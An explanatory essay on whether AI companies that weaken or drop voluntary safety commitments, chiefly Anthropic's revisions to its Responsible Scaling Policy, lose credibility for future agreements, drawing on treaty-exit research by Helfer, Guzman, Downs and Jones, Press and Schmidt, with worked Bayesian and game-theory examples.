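# What revising safety commitments does to the credibility of future AI agreements

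## Safety commitments, and the difference between revising, leaving and breaking one

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test those systems for dangerous abilities and to hold them back if the danger is too great. Governments have made related promises to one another. All these promises are voluntary, so they are valuable to others mainly if others expect them to be kept. Some companies and governments have since weakened or withdrawn their promises, and some of them are now asking others to join new agreements. Scholars of treaties have long argued about whether a state that leaves one agreement is trusted less in the next, and the same question now applies to AI.

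Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case. In February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Nine months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation to govern the pace of frontier AI, including speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI. Should OpenAI or Google believe that Anthropic would keep to such a joint limit?

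A rival could reason that a company which dropped one promise when keeping it looked like a disadvantage will drop the next one too. But Anthropic said it made the change because a safeguard adopted by one developer does little if the others race ahead, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A joint limit would remove that problem, so a rival could also see the new proposal as consistent with the decision to drop the old promise. Other companies also have a stake in how rivals interpret the change. By mid-September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had also called for slower development, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the industry's proposals depend on collaboration.

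### The kinds of commitment

AI companies have made safety pledges to the US government. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of July 2023 contain eight, including pledges to have testers attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and to report publicly on what models can and cannot do. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) lists the first seven companies to make them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The newest such pledge dates from September 2026, when six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

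Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East also made pledges at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text.

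The most detailed promises are in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' own published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that had published one.

Governments have also made commitments to each other. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

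Several of these texts include terms for ending or changing them, and those terms are quite different. The companies that made the 2023 pledges intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document does not specify who judges whether a regulation meets this expiry term, and it has no procedure for a company that wants to leave sooner.

Under the Seoul text, the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that the signatories publish updates and give their reasons. This clause covers the approaches set out in the text's eight numbered paragraphs, one of which contains the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model. It is unclear whether a signatory may change only its methods for keeping that promise or may drop the promise itself, so long as it explains why.

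A company's own framework is looser still. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what changed. Nobody outside the company has to agree, and Anthropic doesn't have to give advance notice. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes tightened it, including one in version 3.2 that gave the Trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

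### Commitment, revision, exit and breach

A commitment is a public statement that an actor will or will not do something, made so that others can rely on it. Plans and aspirations are not commitments in this sense. The current RSP requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals but calls the goals "not hard commitments", so missing one may embarrass the company but does not break a commitment.

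A revision is a change an author makes to the content of a commitment, whether or not the terms allowed it. An exit is an announced departure from a commitment or treaty, usually under its own rules. A breach is a failure to do what a commitment requires while it is still in force.

Anthropic both breached and revised its commitment on how often to evaluate its models. The first RSP called for evaluations every three months. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) recorded that its latest evaluations were three days late. This was a trivial breach, and the company judged the risk minimal. The new version of the policy then extended the interval to six months, which was a revision. An outsider who compared Anthropic's conduct only with the new version would find no breach.

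Some commitments have built-in limits. A conditional commitment binds only if a stated condition holds. Under the current RSP, for example, if Anthropic has an extremely capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. With an escape clause, the obligation applies from the start, but a party can suspend or leave it in stated circumstances.

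Credibility is how likely others think it is that an actor will keep a particular commitment, while reputation is a belief about how the actor tends to behave, based on its past actions. Inspections that would catch a violation, with a penalty to follow, can make a promise credible even if the actor has a poor reputation, and even an excellent reputation can fail to make a promise credible if keeping it would be ruinous. A damaged reputation therefore matters most when a promise has little else to support it, as is the case for most AI safety commitments so far.

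### Why lawful exit differs from breach

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argued that students of international relations had confused leaving a treaty with violating it. He traced the confusion to their use of the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game theory model in which each player can only cooperate or defect, which led them to count both cheating and withdrawal as defection. Yet most modern treaties contain a clause that lets a state withdraw, often by giving notice. Helfer observed that governments would have little reason to write rules for withdrawal if they thought it as bad as violation.

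A state that violates a treaty usually keeps its seat and its vote, whereas a state that withdraws gives up both. Under the law of treaties, the other parties may respond in kind to a violation but not to a lawful withdrawal. Helfer concluded that withdrawing openly may do minimal harm to a state's reputation as law-abiding. The state is following the rules it accepted, and because most treaties are weakly monitored, it could often have cheated quietly instead. Its choice to announce its departure may therefore suggest that it will follow the rules of future treaties as well.

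Helfer qualified this claim. He argued that a state's reputation suffers about as much as a habitual violator's if it leaves treaty after treaty, or if it receives its partners' side of a bargain and withdraws before delivering its own. The United States saw North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty this way, and accused it of having violated the treaty for years beforehand. A state that leaves because circumstances have changed in ways nobody foresaw should suffer less, especially if it explains itself. These claims are reasoned conjecture illustrated with cases, and Helfer did not measure any state's reputation before and after an exit.

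The distinction between revising, leaving and breaking a commitment holds for treaties because of features that a company's framework lacks. No single party can rewrite a treaty, and the other parties know what they were owed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, which gives the others time to object, bargain or prepare. A company that can amend its own policy with immediate effect can nearly always avoid a breach by changing the rule first. A rival can therefore learn very little from the company's clean record of compliance, because the company could have achieved it by changing its promises instead of keeping them.

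Vague wording has a similar effect. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the White House pledges do not say how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could test a model, find serious problems, publish them and still release the model without clearly breaking that pledge.

So outsiders rely on what they took the promise to mean. A footnote in earlier versions of the RSP let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. On the text alone, the 2026 change revised a commitment that had always been conditional. But Williams and Freund, who came to view the new policy fairly favourably, also wrote that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and had failed to correct it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered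 its commitments broken. Their understanding matters more for credibility than the footnote does, because they will apply that understanding to the next promise.

Helfer's test for opportunism applies to safety commitments better than his legal categories do. The test is whether the actor had already collected the benefits of the promise when it left. Safety promises can bring benefits early. Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and a company that later drops such a practice keeps the people it hired. That alone does not make a withdrawal opportunistic, since circumstances may really have changed, but it gives rivals a reason to examine the timing and the explanation closely.

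### Three claims about the cost

People who warn against breaking commitments usually assume that doing so damages an actor's reputation. According to Helfer, other states become reluctant to make agreements with the offender, or demand extra assurances or concessions first. If so, an actor that left or broke a commitment should afterwards get fewer agreements, or worse terms, than a comparable actor that stayed. Part of that loss should come from parties whom the departure did not hurt. Injured partners may retaliate without changing their view of the offender's character, so reputation is the more likely explanation when uninjured parties also grow wary.

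A narrower claim is that the damage to reputation is limited to the issue concerned. Helfer noted work suggesting that a state has many reputations, which vary by subject or even by treaty. If that is right, when a company dropped a promise to pause, its rivals would doubt its word on limits to AI development, but its cloud suppliers would sign contracts with it as before. Evidence that leaving one commitment damages cooperation on a different issue would count against this claim.

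Sceptics claim that the damage to credibility is overstated. Their claim is stronger if partners sign new agreements with the offender on ordinary terms, or if the partners' interests and the offender's power predict the partners' behaviour better than the offender's record does. It is also stronger if people disapprove of a broken promise in a survey but then do nothing about it. The three claims are partly compatible, because the damage can be real, limited to one issue and smaller than the warnings imply. Only the extreme sceptical position, that there is no damage at all, contradicts the first claim.

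All of them are hard to test, because an agreement that nobody proposed for lack of trust in the likely partner leaves no record. Actors who expect severe consequences for leaving also tend to stay, so the departures that do occur may disproportionately be those with mild consequences.

### Why evidence about states matters, and where it fits badly

Most of the available evidence concerns states. Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties, whereas AI safety commitments are about three years old and only about a dozen companies have frameworks to revise. The evidence from states is relevant because AI developers, like states, want to bind rivals they cannot command, often without a reliable way to check what those rivals do. Some AI commitments are also between states.

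The comparison with treaties is weak in several ways. Most of the companies' pledges, unlike treaties, are not legally binding. The parties to a treaty also have obligations to each other, whereas a framework that a company adopts alone has no other party. Employees, customers, regulators and competitors relied on it to different degrees and may disagree about whether the company broke it. Companies can also merge, be bought or go out of business, which makes remembering their past conduct less useful to those who deal with them.

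Above all, governments have authority over firms, and no comparable authority exists over the United States or China. A legislature can turn a pledge into a duty, as the White House text anticipated, and Williams and Freund point out that the frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once an enforced rule binds every developer, a rival has less need to trust Anthropic's word.

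Some of these differences raise the estimate and others lower it. A state that withdraws properly gets credit for following a procedure that others agreed to, while a company that wrote its own procedure has a weaker claim to that credit. But no one should have fully believed a promise that its author could always rewrite, and rivals who discounted it from the start have less trust to lose.

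## Theories of how a broken commitment affects the next

Most theories of reputation build on the idea that conduct changes beliefs only when it surprises observers. A rival that never fully believed a promise therefore learns little when the actor drops it. The theories disagree about how broadly a broken promise damages the actor's credibility. It might count against everything the actor says afterwards or only against similar promises. It might also have no effect once observers consider what the actor now stands to gain.

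### One reputation for every agreement

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that self-interested governments may keep agreements even when breaking one would benefit them in the short run, partly because they fear retaliation and partly to protect their reputations. A strong version of this view had become standard by the time Downs and Jones surveyed the field in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002). It holds that a state has a single reputation for keeping its word, and that breaking any agreement damages that reputation and makes other states less willing to cooperate on anything.

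Partners hurt by a breach may also retaliate, and Downs and Jones distinguished this reciprocity from reputation. Publicising breaches will improve compliance if states comply because they fear the opinion of outsiders, but not if they fear only the victims, who already know about the breach.

Downs and Jones complained that nobody had justified the standard view in detail. The legal scholar Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, agreed that a good theory was missing and sketched a simple one. In his theory, observers know what a state would gain by breaking an agreement, leaving reputation aside. They expect a state with a good reputation to resist that temptation up to some size X, and a state with a poor reputation to resist it only up to a smaller size Y. Both states comply when the temptation is below Y and break the agreement when it is above X, so observers can learn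 which kind of state they are dealing with only when it is between Y and X.

Iceland would therefore gain no credit for honouring a treaty in which it promised not to invade Lesotho. A state would also not lose standing for neglecting an environmental treaty while a civil war made parts of the country unsafe for its officials. By the same logic, an AI company earns little trust by pledging to run tests that it already runs. Guzman claimed only that reputation matters at the margin, and that a strong enough reason to break an agreement will outweigh it.

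### How much one broken promise should matter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a sense of the size of the effect. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an actor is one of two types. A reliable actor keeps a promise 95% of the time and an opportunist 60% of the time. Observers start out 70% confident that the actor is reliable, so they give its next promise this chance of being kept:

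0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.665 + 0.180 = 0.845

The actor now breaks a promise without explanation. Reliable actors do this 5% of the time and opportunists 40%. The chance of meeting a reliable actor that breaks its promise was 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the chance of meeting an opportunist that does so was 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.120. Reliable actors thus account for 0.035 out of a total of 0.155, or 22.6%. That is the observers' new level of confidence, and their estimate for the next promise falls to:

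0.226 × 0.95 + 0.774 × 0.60 = 0.215 + 0.464 = 0.68

Now suppose instead that the actor left in hard circumstances, which would have led 50% of reliable actors and 70% of opportunists to leave as well. The two chances become 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35 and 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21. Reliable actors account for 0.35 out of 0.56, or 62.5%, and the estimate for the next promise, made in ordinary circumstances, is:

0.625 × 0.95 + 0.375 × 0.60 = 0.594 + 0.225 = 0.82

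Abandoning a commitment for no apparent reason lowers an actor's credibility by about 17 percentage points, while the same outward act in hard circumstances lowers it by fewer than three. The drops differ because an opportunist is eight times as likely as a reliable actor to abandon a commitment for no apparent reason, but only 1.4 times as likely to do so when circumstances are hard. If both types were equally likely to abandon it, doing so would not change the actor's credibility, as in Guzman's civil war example.

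Small losses add up, however. With these figures, about six excusable exits do as much damage as one unexplained break, which fits Helfer's view that a state's reputation suffers if it leaves treaty after treaty. Trust is also slower to rebuild than to lose, since after the unexplained break the actor would have to keep five promises in a row to restore observers' initial confidence.

Observers often cannot tell whether an excuse is genuine. If they considered hard and ordinary times equally likely beforehand, the exit would lower their estimate to 0.79. That is closer to the figure for an excused exit than to the figure for an unexcused one, because exits are more common in hard times, so an exit makes the excuse more believable. This holds only if the actor cannot manufacture the excuse. An opportunist that can always find one deserves less benefit of the doubt.

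### Why the damage may stop at similar agreements

The example assumes that a single type governs everything the actor does. Downs and Jones thought this assumption was the standard view's mistake. States keep some treaties much more faithfully than others, even within one field, and a single reputation cannot easily explain that. If reliability came from national character, a state should be about equally reliable everywhere. A state that chose its reliability strategically might well be more dependable on trade than on the environment, but its partners would notice the pattern and form separate expectations, so the state would have several reputations.

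Downs and Jones explained the pattern by changes in the burden of complying with a treaty. Recessions, elections and shifts in the state's administrative capacity change this burden, and they affect some treaties more than others. A mild recession may make it harder for a state to repay its loans on time but have little effect on how it carries out a pesticide agreement. A state leaves an agreement when the burden of complying exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. Observers should therefore become more doubtful only about agreements whose burden comes from the same or a similar source and that the state values no more than the one it left.

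Suppose a party has two agreements, one worth 10 to it and the other worth 20, and the same pressure drives the burden of keeping both. Normally that burden is 6 for each, so the party gains 4 from the first and 14 from the second. If the burden of each rises to 12, the party would lose 2 by keeping the first but still gain 8 by keeping the second, so it leaves the first and stays in the second.

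Suppose a party leaves an agreement worth 10 to it because the cost of staying has risen above 10, though it is still well below 20. Its partners in a second agreement, worth 20 and subject to the same pressure, have no reason for alarm. Its partners in a third, worth 9 and also subject to that pressure, should expect to lose it. Partners in a fourth, also worth 9 but with costs that depend on something else, learn nothing from the exit. If the party had instead left the agreement worth 20, the cost must have risen above 20, so it would have left the agreement worth 10 as well.

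This reassurance depends on observers knowing roughly how high the cost went. Suppose they knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 25. Before the exit, they would have put the chance that it exceeded 20 at one in five. Once the party left the agreement worth 10, they would know the cost had passed 10, and that chance would rise to one in three. Leaving a minor agreement can therefore cast some doubt on the party's commitment to a major one, especially when outsiders cannot see what pressure the party was under.

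Downs and Jones illustrated the theory with an incident in Haiti, where a few local security men turned back American troops trying to land on a UN mission. A US policy maker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Yet nobody rushed to reassure Germany, because German officials would never have thought that Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. Smaller states that thought they mattered no more to Washington than Haiti did had more reason to worry. Reputation therefore protects powerful partners best, at least in agreements such as alliances and trade deals, where a state can break its word to one partner and keep it to another. When the members share the benefit, as in an environmental treaty, a breach affects everyone, and the importance of the whole agreement counts for more.

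Governments sometimes punish a breach in one area by acting in another. Downs and Jones attributed most such cases to coercion rather than to a single reputation that covers every area. A state that has lost trust in an offender reduces cooperation where it fears another breach would hurt it most, while a state trying to coerce the offender reduces cooperation where that will hurt the offender most. The United States, for example, periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights, but did not threaten to oppose its participation in environmental or arms agreements.

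The theory requires observers to know how much a party values each agreement and what determines how burdensome compliance is. Downs and Jones conceded that states may not draw such fine distinctions in practice. They also made an exception for new states, which have not yet shown a consistent pattern of keeping some kinds of agreement better than others. A single breach can therefore damage a new state's reputation across more kinds of agreement. AI developers resemble new states in this respect because they have been making public commitments for only a few years.

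Guzman accepted that states might have separate reputations in different areas but denied that this made reputation unimportant. If a state's reputation on trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more than it would affect a single overall one. A state that wants future trade deals has a stronger reason to keep its current ones, but it has less reason to comply in areas where it wants little from others. The total effect of reputation could be larger or smaller than if each state had only one.

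### Whose reputation it is

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objected that Guzman's theory treats a state as a single person with a very long life, when its decisions are made by a succession of governments. A government with two years left in office will weigh about two years of consequences, even though the damage to the state may last much longer. Fear of losing reputation is therefore weaker than the theory implies, and it varies with how long the government has left in office.

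A change of government also affects what observers can learn from the past. Brewster considered the claim that the Bush administration had damaged American standing by violating the Geneva Conventions at Guantanamo Bay. If observers attributed the violations to the administration's own views, they could regain confidence soon after a new administration took office. If they attributed them to what American voters would support, recovery would take longer. If they blamed the freedom the American system gives presidents in wartime, recovery might require constitutional change or a long record of restraint. Reputation would then do little to discipline presidents, because no single president could change it much. Rivals may similarly blame a company's broken promise on its chief executive, its board or the pressure of competition, and a new chief executive would fix only the first of these problems.

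In a later book, Guzman compared the effect of a violation to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further out. In reply, Brewster doubted that damage to a state's reputation must spread from one issue to another, because a breach may reflect a change of policy rather than a general disregard for law. If a Green party won an election, its government might be more likely to honour environmental treaties and less likely to honour a trade agreement that restricted environmental rules. Breaching the trade agreement could then make other states more confident that it would keep its environmental commitments.

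States may also need the cooperation of a state they no longer trust. Members of a climate treaty are unlikely to shut out a country that misses its emissions target, because its emissions harm them whether it belongs or not. Brewster suggested they might do better to offer it aid or easier terms. Partners may let a state with a poor record join a new agreement of this kind because they need its cooperation, so membership alone is weak evidence that its reputation survived.

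### Friends, rivals and present interests

The strongest sceptics about reputation have mostly studied resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, in military crises. Resolve differs from reliability in keeping agreements, since a state can be quick to fight and still be careless about its treaties. But the sceptics' arguments concern how observers use past conduct of any kind, and both sides of the wider debate draw on them.

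Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, tested ideas from social psychology against crises before the First World War. The theory is that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they like to its circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its opponents are pleased, attribute the retreat to the situation and still expect it to fight next time. When an ally backs down, its friends are dismayed and conclude that it is weak. Mercer's view, as summarised in Foreign Affairs' *Credibility Trap* (2024), is that leaders tend to believe their adversaries are resolute and their allies weak-willed.

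Mercer also thought that leaders misjudge what others think of them. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes an article in which Mercer says that when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that American credibility was at stake. The French were worried too, but they feared that American resolve would start a major war over territory of little strategic value, according to a passage reproduced in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*.

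If the theory also holds for promises, a party that leaves one agreement will have different reputations with different partners. Those who wanted the agreement to last will attribute the exit to the party's character, while those glad to see it end will attribute it to circumstances. Neither Guzman nor Downs and Jones allow for a reputation that depends on the observer as well as the act.

The political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and hardly consider its past behaviour. His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, used British and American archives from the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down in those years, yet its credibility in London and Washington grew. American and British leaders worried constantly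 about their own reputations but did not judge the Soviets by theirs. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press argued that German decisions in the 1930s followed the same pattern. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that Press had set up a false choice. Observers cannot see how much a state cares about an issue, so they infer it partly from the state's past actions. By the time a crisis starts, that inference is already part of how they see the state's interests, and nobody needs to mention the earlier episode. Argentina's leaders invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 believing that Britain would not fight for the islands, a belief the foreign minister based on British conduct from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia. A historian who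 read only the crisis records from after the invasion would find no direct sign of that reasoning.

Past conduct should therefore matter most before a crisis, when a state decides whether to challenge another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and assumed the effect faded to zero over ten years. After they controlled for military power, alliances, geography and how often a state got into disputes, a state that had yielded the year before was still more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in a decade.

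The effect was weaker for states and issues outside the original dispute. Yielding raised the chance of a challenge by over 100% when the former opponent was counted among the potential challengers, and by about 60% when it was excluded. A state that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. The effect persisted after the leader who had backed down left office, which is evidence against the idea that a new government starts afresh, at least in its reputation for resolve.

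These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that past conduct doesn't matter, but they don't prove that observers were learning from it. A state may yield because it has become weaker in a way the data don't capture, and the same weakness may invite the next challenge. The effect remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, which rules out permanent weaknesses as the explanation but not recent ones. They also left open whether reputations for honesty and reliability spread in the same way.

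Part of the disagreement is about what "reputation" means. In an exchange in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, the sceptic Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain accepted that reputation, if it simply means a state's record, probably influences the state's potential adversaries, but rejected the conclusion that leaders often draw from this, that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

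### Escape clauses with a price

If keeping a promise can suddenly become much more burdensome, the parties might do better to plan for it. Downs and Jones pointed out that treaties almost never threaten to end all cooperation permanently after a single breach. Each party knows that it may need leniency one day, so the parties accept occasional lapses and keep the penalties moderate.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modeled this reasoning in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Two governments set trade barriers each year. Each does better in any one year by raising its own barriers, but both do better over time if neither raises them. Domestic firms press for protection, and nobody can predict how hard they will press in future years. An escape clause in the agreement lets a government raise its barriers for a year if it publicly pays a penalty. It then returns to the agreement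 with its reputation intact.

The outcome depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a government gains 2 from raising its barriers in an ordinary year, 6 in a bad year and 12 in a very bad one, and that future cooperation is worth 8 to it. (In the full model, the value of cooperation also depends on the penalty.) With a penalty of 1, the government raises its barriers every year, and the agreement achieves very little. With a penalty of 10, it complies in ordinary and bad years but leaves the agreement permanently in a very bad one, because both the gain and the penalty exceed the value of future cooperation. With a penalty of 4, it complies in ordinary years, raises its barriers and accepts the penalty in the others, and never leaves.

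A government that uses the escape clause pays the penalty voluntarily, because continued cooperation is worth more to it than the penalty. Its partners tolerate the lapse because they may need the clause themselves. An international institution only has to confirm the payment and tell the other governments. Without the clause, cooperation survives only if both governments value the future enough to resist the largest temptation that could arise. The clause allows even fairly impatient governments to cooperate, provided the penalty is low enough. Rosendorff and Milner concluded that escape clauses make agreements last longer. The clauses also make agreements easier to reach, since a government will bargain less hard over terms if it can later get temporary relief from them.

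They supported the model with examples but did not test it statistically. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member protect an industry that imports have seriously injured, but the member must compensate the affected exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. The postwar Bretton Woods system let countries in "fundamental disequilibrium" devalue their currencies, usually alongside painful economic reforms.

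The model covers temporary relief in exchange for an agreed penalty. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, found a similar trade-off for permanent withdrawal. An easy exit works like insurance and encourages states to join and to promise more, but it also gives members less reason to invest in an agreement that their partners may abandon. If exit is too hard, some states will refuse to join and others will break the rules when compliance becomes harder. A company that can rewrite its own safety policy has, in effect, an escape clause. If using it carries no penalty, the model predicts that the company will do so whenever the policy becomes inconvenient.

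### Where the predictions differ

Many observations fit several of these theories. If a state leaves an agreement and its partners then treat that state more warily, they may have lowered their opinion of it, started to retaliate, or noticed that its interests have changed. The observations in the table distinguish better between the theories.

| What observers do after a party leaves an agreement | What it supports | What it counts against |
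|---|---|---|
| Parties that the exit did not hurt become wary of the leaver on unrelated issues | A single reputation | Downs and Jones; Press |
| They become wary only about agreements with the same source of cost and equal or lower value | Downs and Jones | A single reputation |
| They forgive an exit that most reliable actors would also have made | Guzman | The view that every exit does equal damage |
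| Trust returns when a new government takes office | Brewster's case in which observers blame the old government | A reputation that belongs to the state |
| Those who disliked the exit blame the leaver's character, and those who welcomed it do not | Mercer | Any theory in which all observers learn the same lesson |
| Past conduct predicts nothing once power and interests are known | Press | Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, if the measure of interests does not itself rest on past conduct |
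| A party that paid an agreed price keeps its partners' cooperation | Rosendorff and Milner | The view that any departure damages trust |

Press's prediction is the hardest to test. A researcher who controls for a state's interests may unknowingly remove the effect of its record, because observers partly learned those interests from the record. Survey experiments can avoid this problem by describing two states that differ only in their past conduct, though respondents are usually not the people who negotiate treaties. Records of real agreements reflect the decisions of actual negotiators, but the states involved differ in more than their past conduct. Researchers can also use these records to test the political scientist Averell Schmidt's theory that the experience of having a partner leave an agreement matters more than what outsiders conclude from watching.

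## What happened to states that left treaties

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tests whether first-hand experience of a treaty exit matters more than watching one, by comparing states that belonged to the treaty at the time with states that did not. The data come from the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register where states deposit their treaties, and cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals.

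Some of those withdrawals were joint decisions, such as the termination of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Schmidt classified 572 as unilateral exits, in which one state leaves and the others stay bound, and focused on the 222 in which that state was the first to leave. One exit can prompt others, and states that expect more exits may change their behaviour in advance, which would blur the comparison. In all but two of the 222 cases, the timing of the exit complied with the treaty's withdrawal clause. The results therefore show the consequences of leaving by the rules and provide little evidence about breach.

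### Comparing members with outsiders

Schmidt measured cooperation with a state that had left a treaty by counting how many treaties another state ratified each year that the leaving state had already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties the United States already belonged to, so Canada's score towards the United States that year was four.

A fall in this score after an exit could have nothing to do with the exit, because states might be ratifying fewer treaties in general. Schmidt therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among members. In a made-up example, state C leaves a treaty to which A and B also belong. Four other states share treaties with C, but not that one. Before the exit, A and B each ratify an average of 1.5 treaties with C, and afterwards 0.5. The four outsiders go from an average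 of 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit on each fellow member is:

(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.5

Half of the members' decline was part of a general trend, and the exit accounts for the other half.

This comparison works only if members and outsiders would have followed the same trend without the exit. To make that more plausible, Schmidt matched each member with outsiders that, over the previous four years, had joined treaties with the departing state about as often, traded with it about as much, and had about as many of its other treaties still open to them. Schmidt also matched them on national power, democracy and the age of their political regime.

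### How much cooperation the leavers lost

Over the seven years from a state's exit, its fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it, relative to the matched outsiders. The gap was 5.3% after one year and 9.8% after four. Ten years after the exit, fellow members were still cooperating with the state less than before it left. Outsiders' behaviour did not change.

These details come from a working paper, but Schmidt reported the same 7.9% in the 2023 American Journal of Political Science article. In a summary for the journal's website, Schmidt repeated that exit had no significant effect on outsiders.

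The average treaty had about 25 members, and each had joined the leaver in 2.1 treaties in the year before the exit. At that rate, they would have made about 368 ratifications (25 × 2.1 × 7) over seven years. A 7.9% reduction removes 29 of these, or a little over one treaty out of about 15 for each member. The leavers clearly lost some ratifications, but their former partners still joined them in most of the agreements they would otherwise have joined.

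Schmidt checked whether the leavers had caused the decline themselves. They did join fewer treaties after an exit, but they did not avoid their former partners in particular. Schmidt also checked whether the exit was only a symptom of relations that had already soured. Treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier showed no significant decline in the years before the actual exit. This is evidence against a gradual worsening of relations, but the test would not detect a sudden change in the leaver's interests at the time of the exit. A new government is the most obvious source of such a change, but the effect was about the same whether or not the leaver's leadership had changed.

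### Damaged relations or lost reputation

Any government can learn that a state has left a treaty, so if an exit mainly revealed that the state was unreliable, governments outside the treaty should have become warier too. They did not, so Schmidt concluded that exit does its harm through fellow members' direct experience. They see a partner renounce a shared obligation, have to defend the treaty in public, and bear any losses that follow. In this account, leaving damages the state's relationships with those members but not its wider standing, so the effect resembles reciprocity more than reputation.

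The gap between members and outsiders was wider for treaties with 20 or more members than for smaller ones. Schmidt used this to answer the objection that outsiders may not have noticed the exits. If that were the reason, the gap should have been widest for small treaties, because outsiders are least likely to hear of exits from them.

The outsiders' lack of response is weaker evidence against a reputational effect than it first appears. Nearly all of these exits were lawful, and Helfer had already argued that a state gives others little reason to doubt its word when it leaves openly and by the rules. Ratification is also an imprecise measure of trust. A treaty with dozens of parties rarely depends on any one of them, so a government that had lost some faith in the departing state might well ratify it anyway. Fellow members did ratify less, so the measure can detect some effect, but it could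 miss a modest loss of trust among outsiders.

The reason members would cut back in this way is also unclear. Declining to ratify a treaty because the leaver belongs to it would be an odd way to retaliate, since the state would also forgo cooperation with all the other parties. Perhaps members become less interested in joint projects that the leaver promotes, or start new ones without it. The statistics don't show which of these explanations is right.

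If the pattern carries over to AI, a company that renounces a joint pledge is more likely to lose credibility with the other signatories than with outsiders. The companies that made promises together in Seoul are roughly like treaty members, so if one of them renounced its promise, the others would experience the exit directly. When a company rewrites its own safety framework, its rivals are closer to outsiders, and the treaty record gives less reason to expect them to hold the change against it.

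### Which exits did the most damage

Schmidt called trade and security agreements "direct cost" treaties. An exit from a trade agreement can quickly reduce the remaining members' exports, and an exit from a security agreement can leave them vulnerable. Schmidt called human rights and environmental agreements "diffuse cost" treaties. Human rights treaties mostly govern how states treat their own people, so an exit does little harm to other governments, while the harm from leaving an environmental treaty is spread across members and outsiders.

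After a state left a treaty, whether on economics and security or on human rights and the environment, fellow members ratified fewer treaties of the same kind with it. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a much weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and something else may have caused that decline, since members showed signs of pulling back before the exit.

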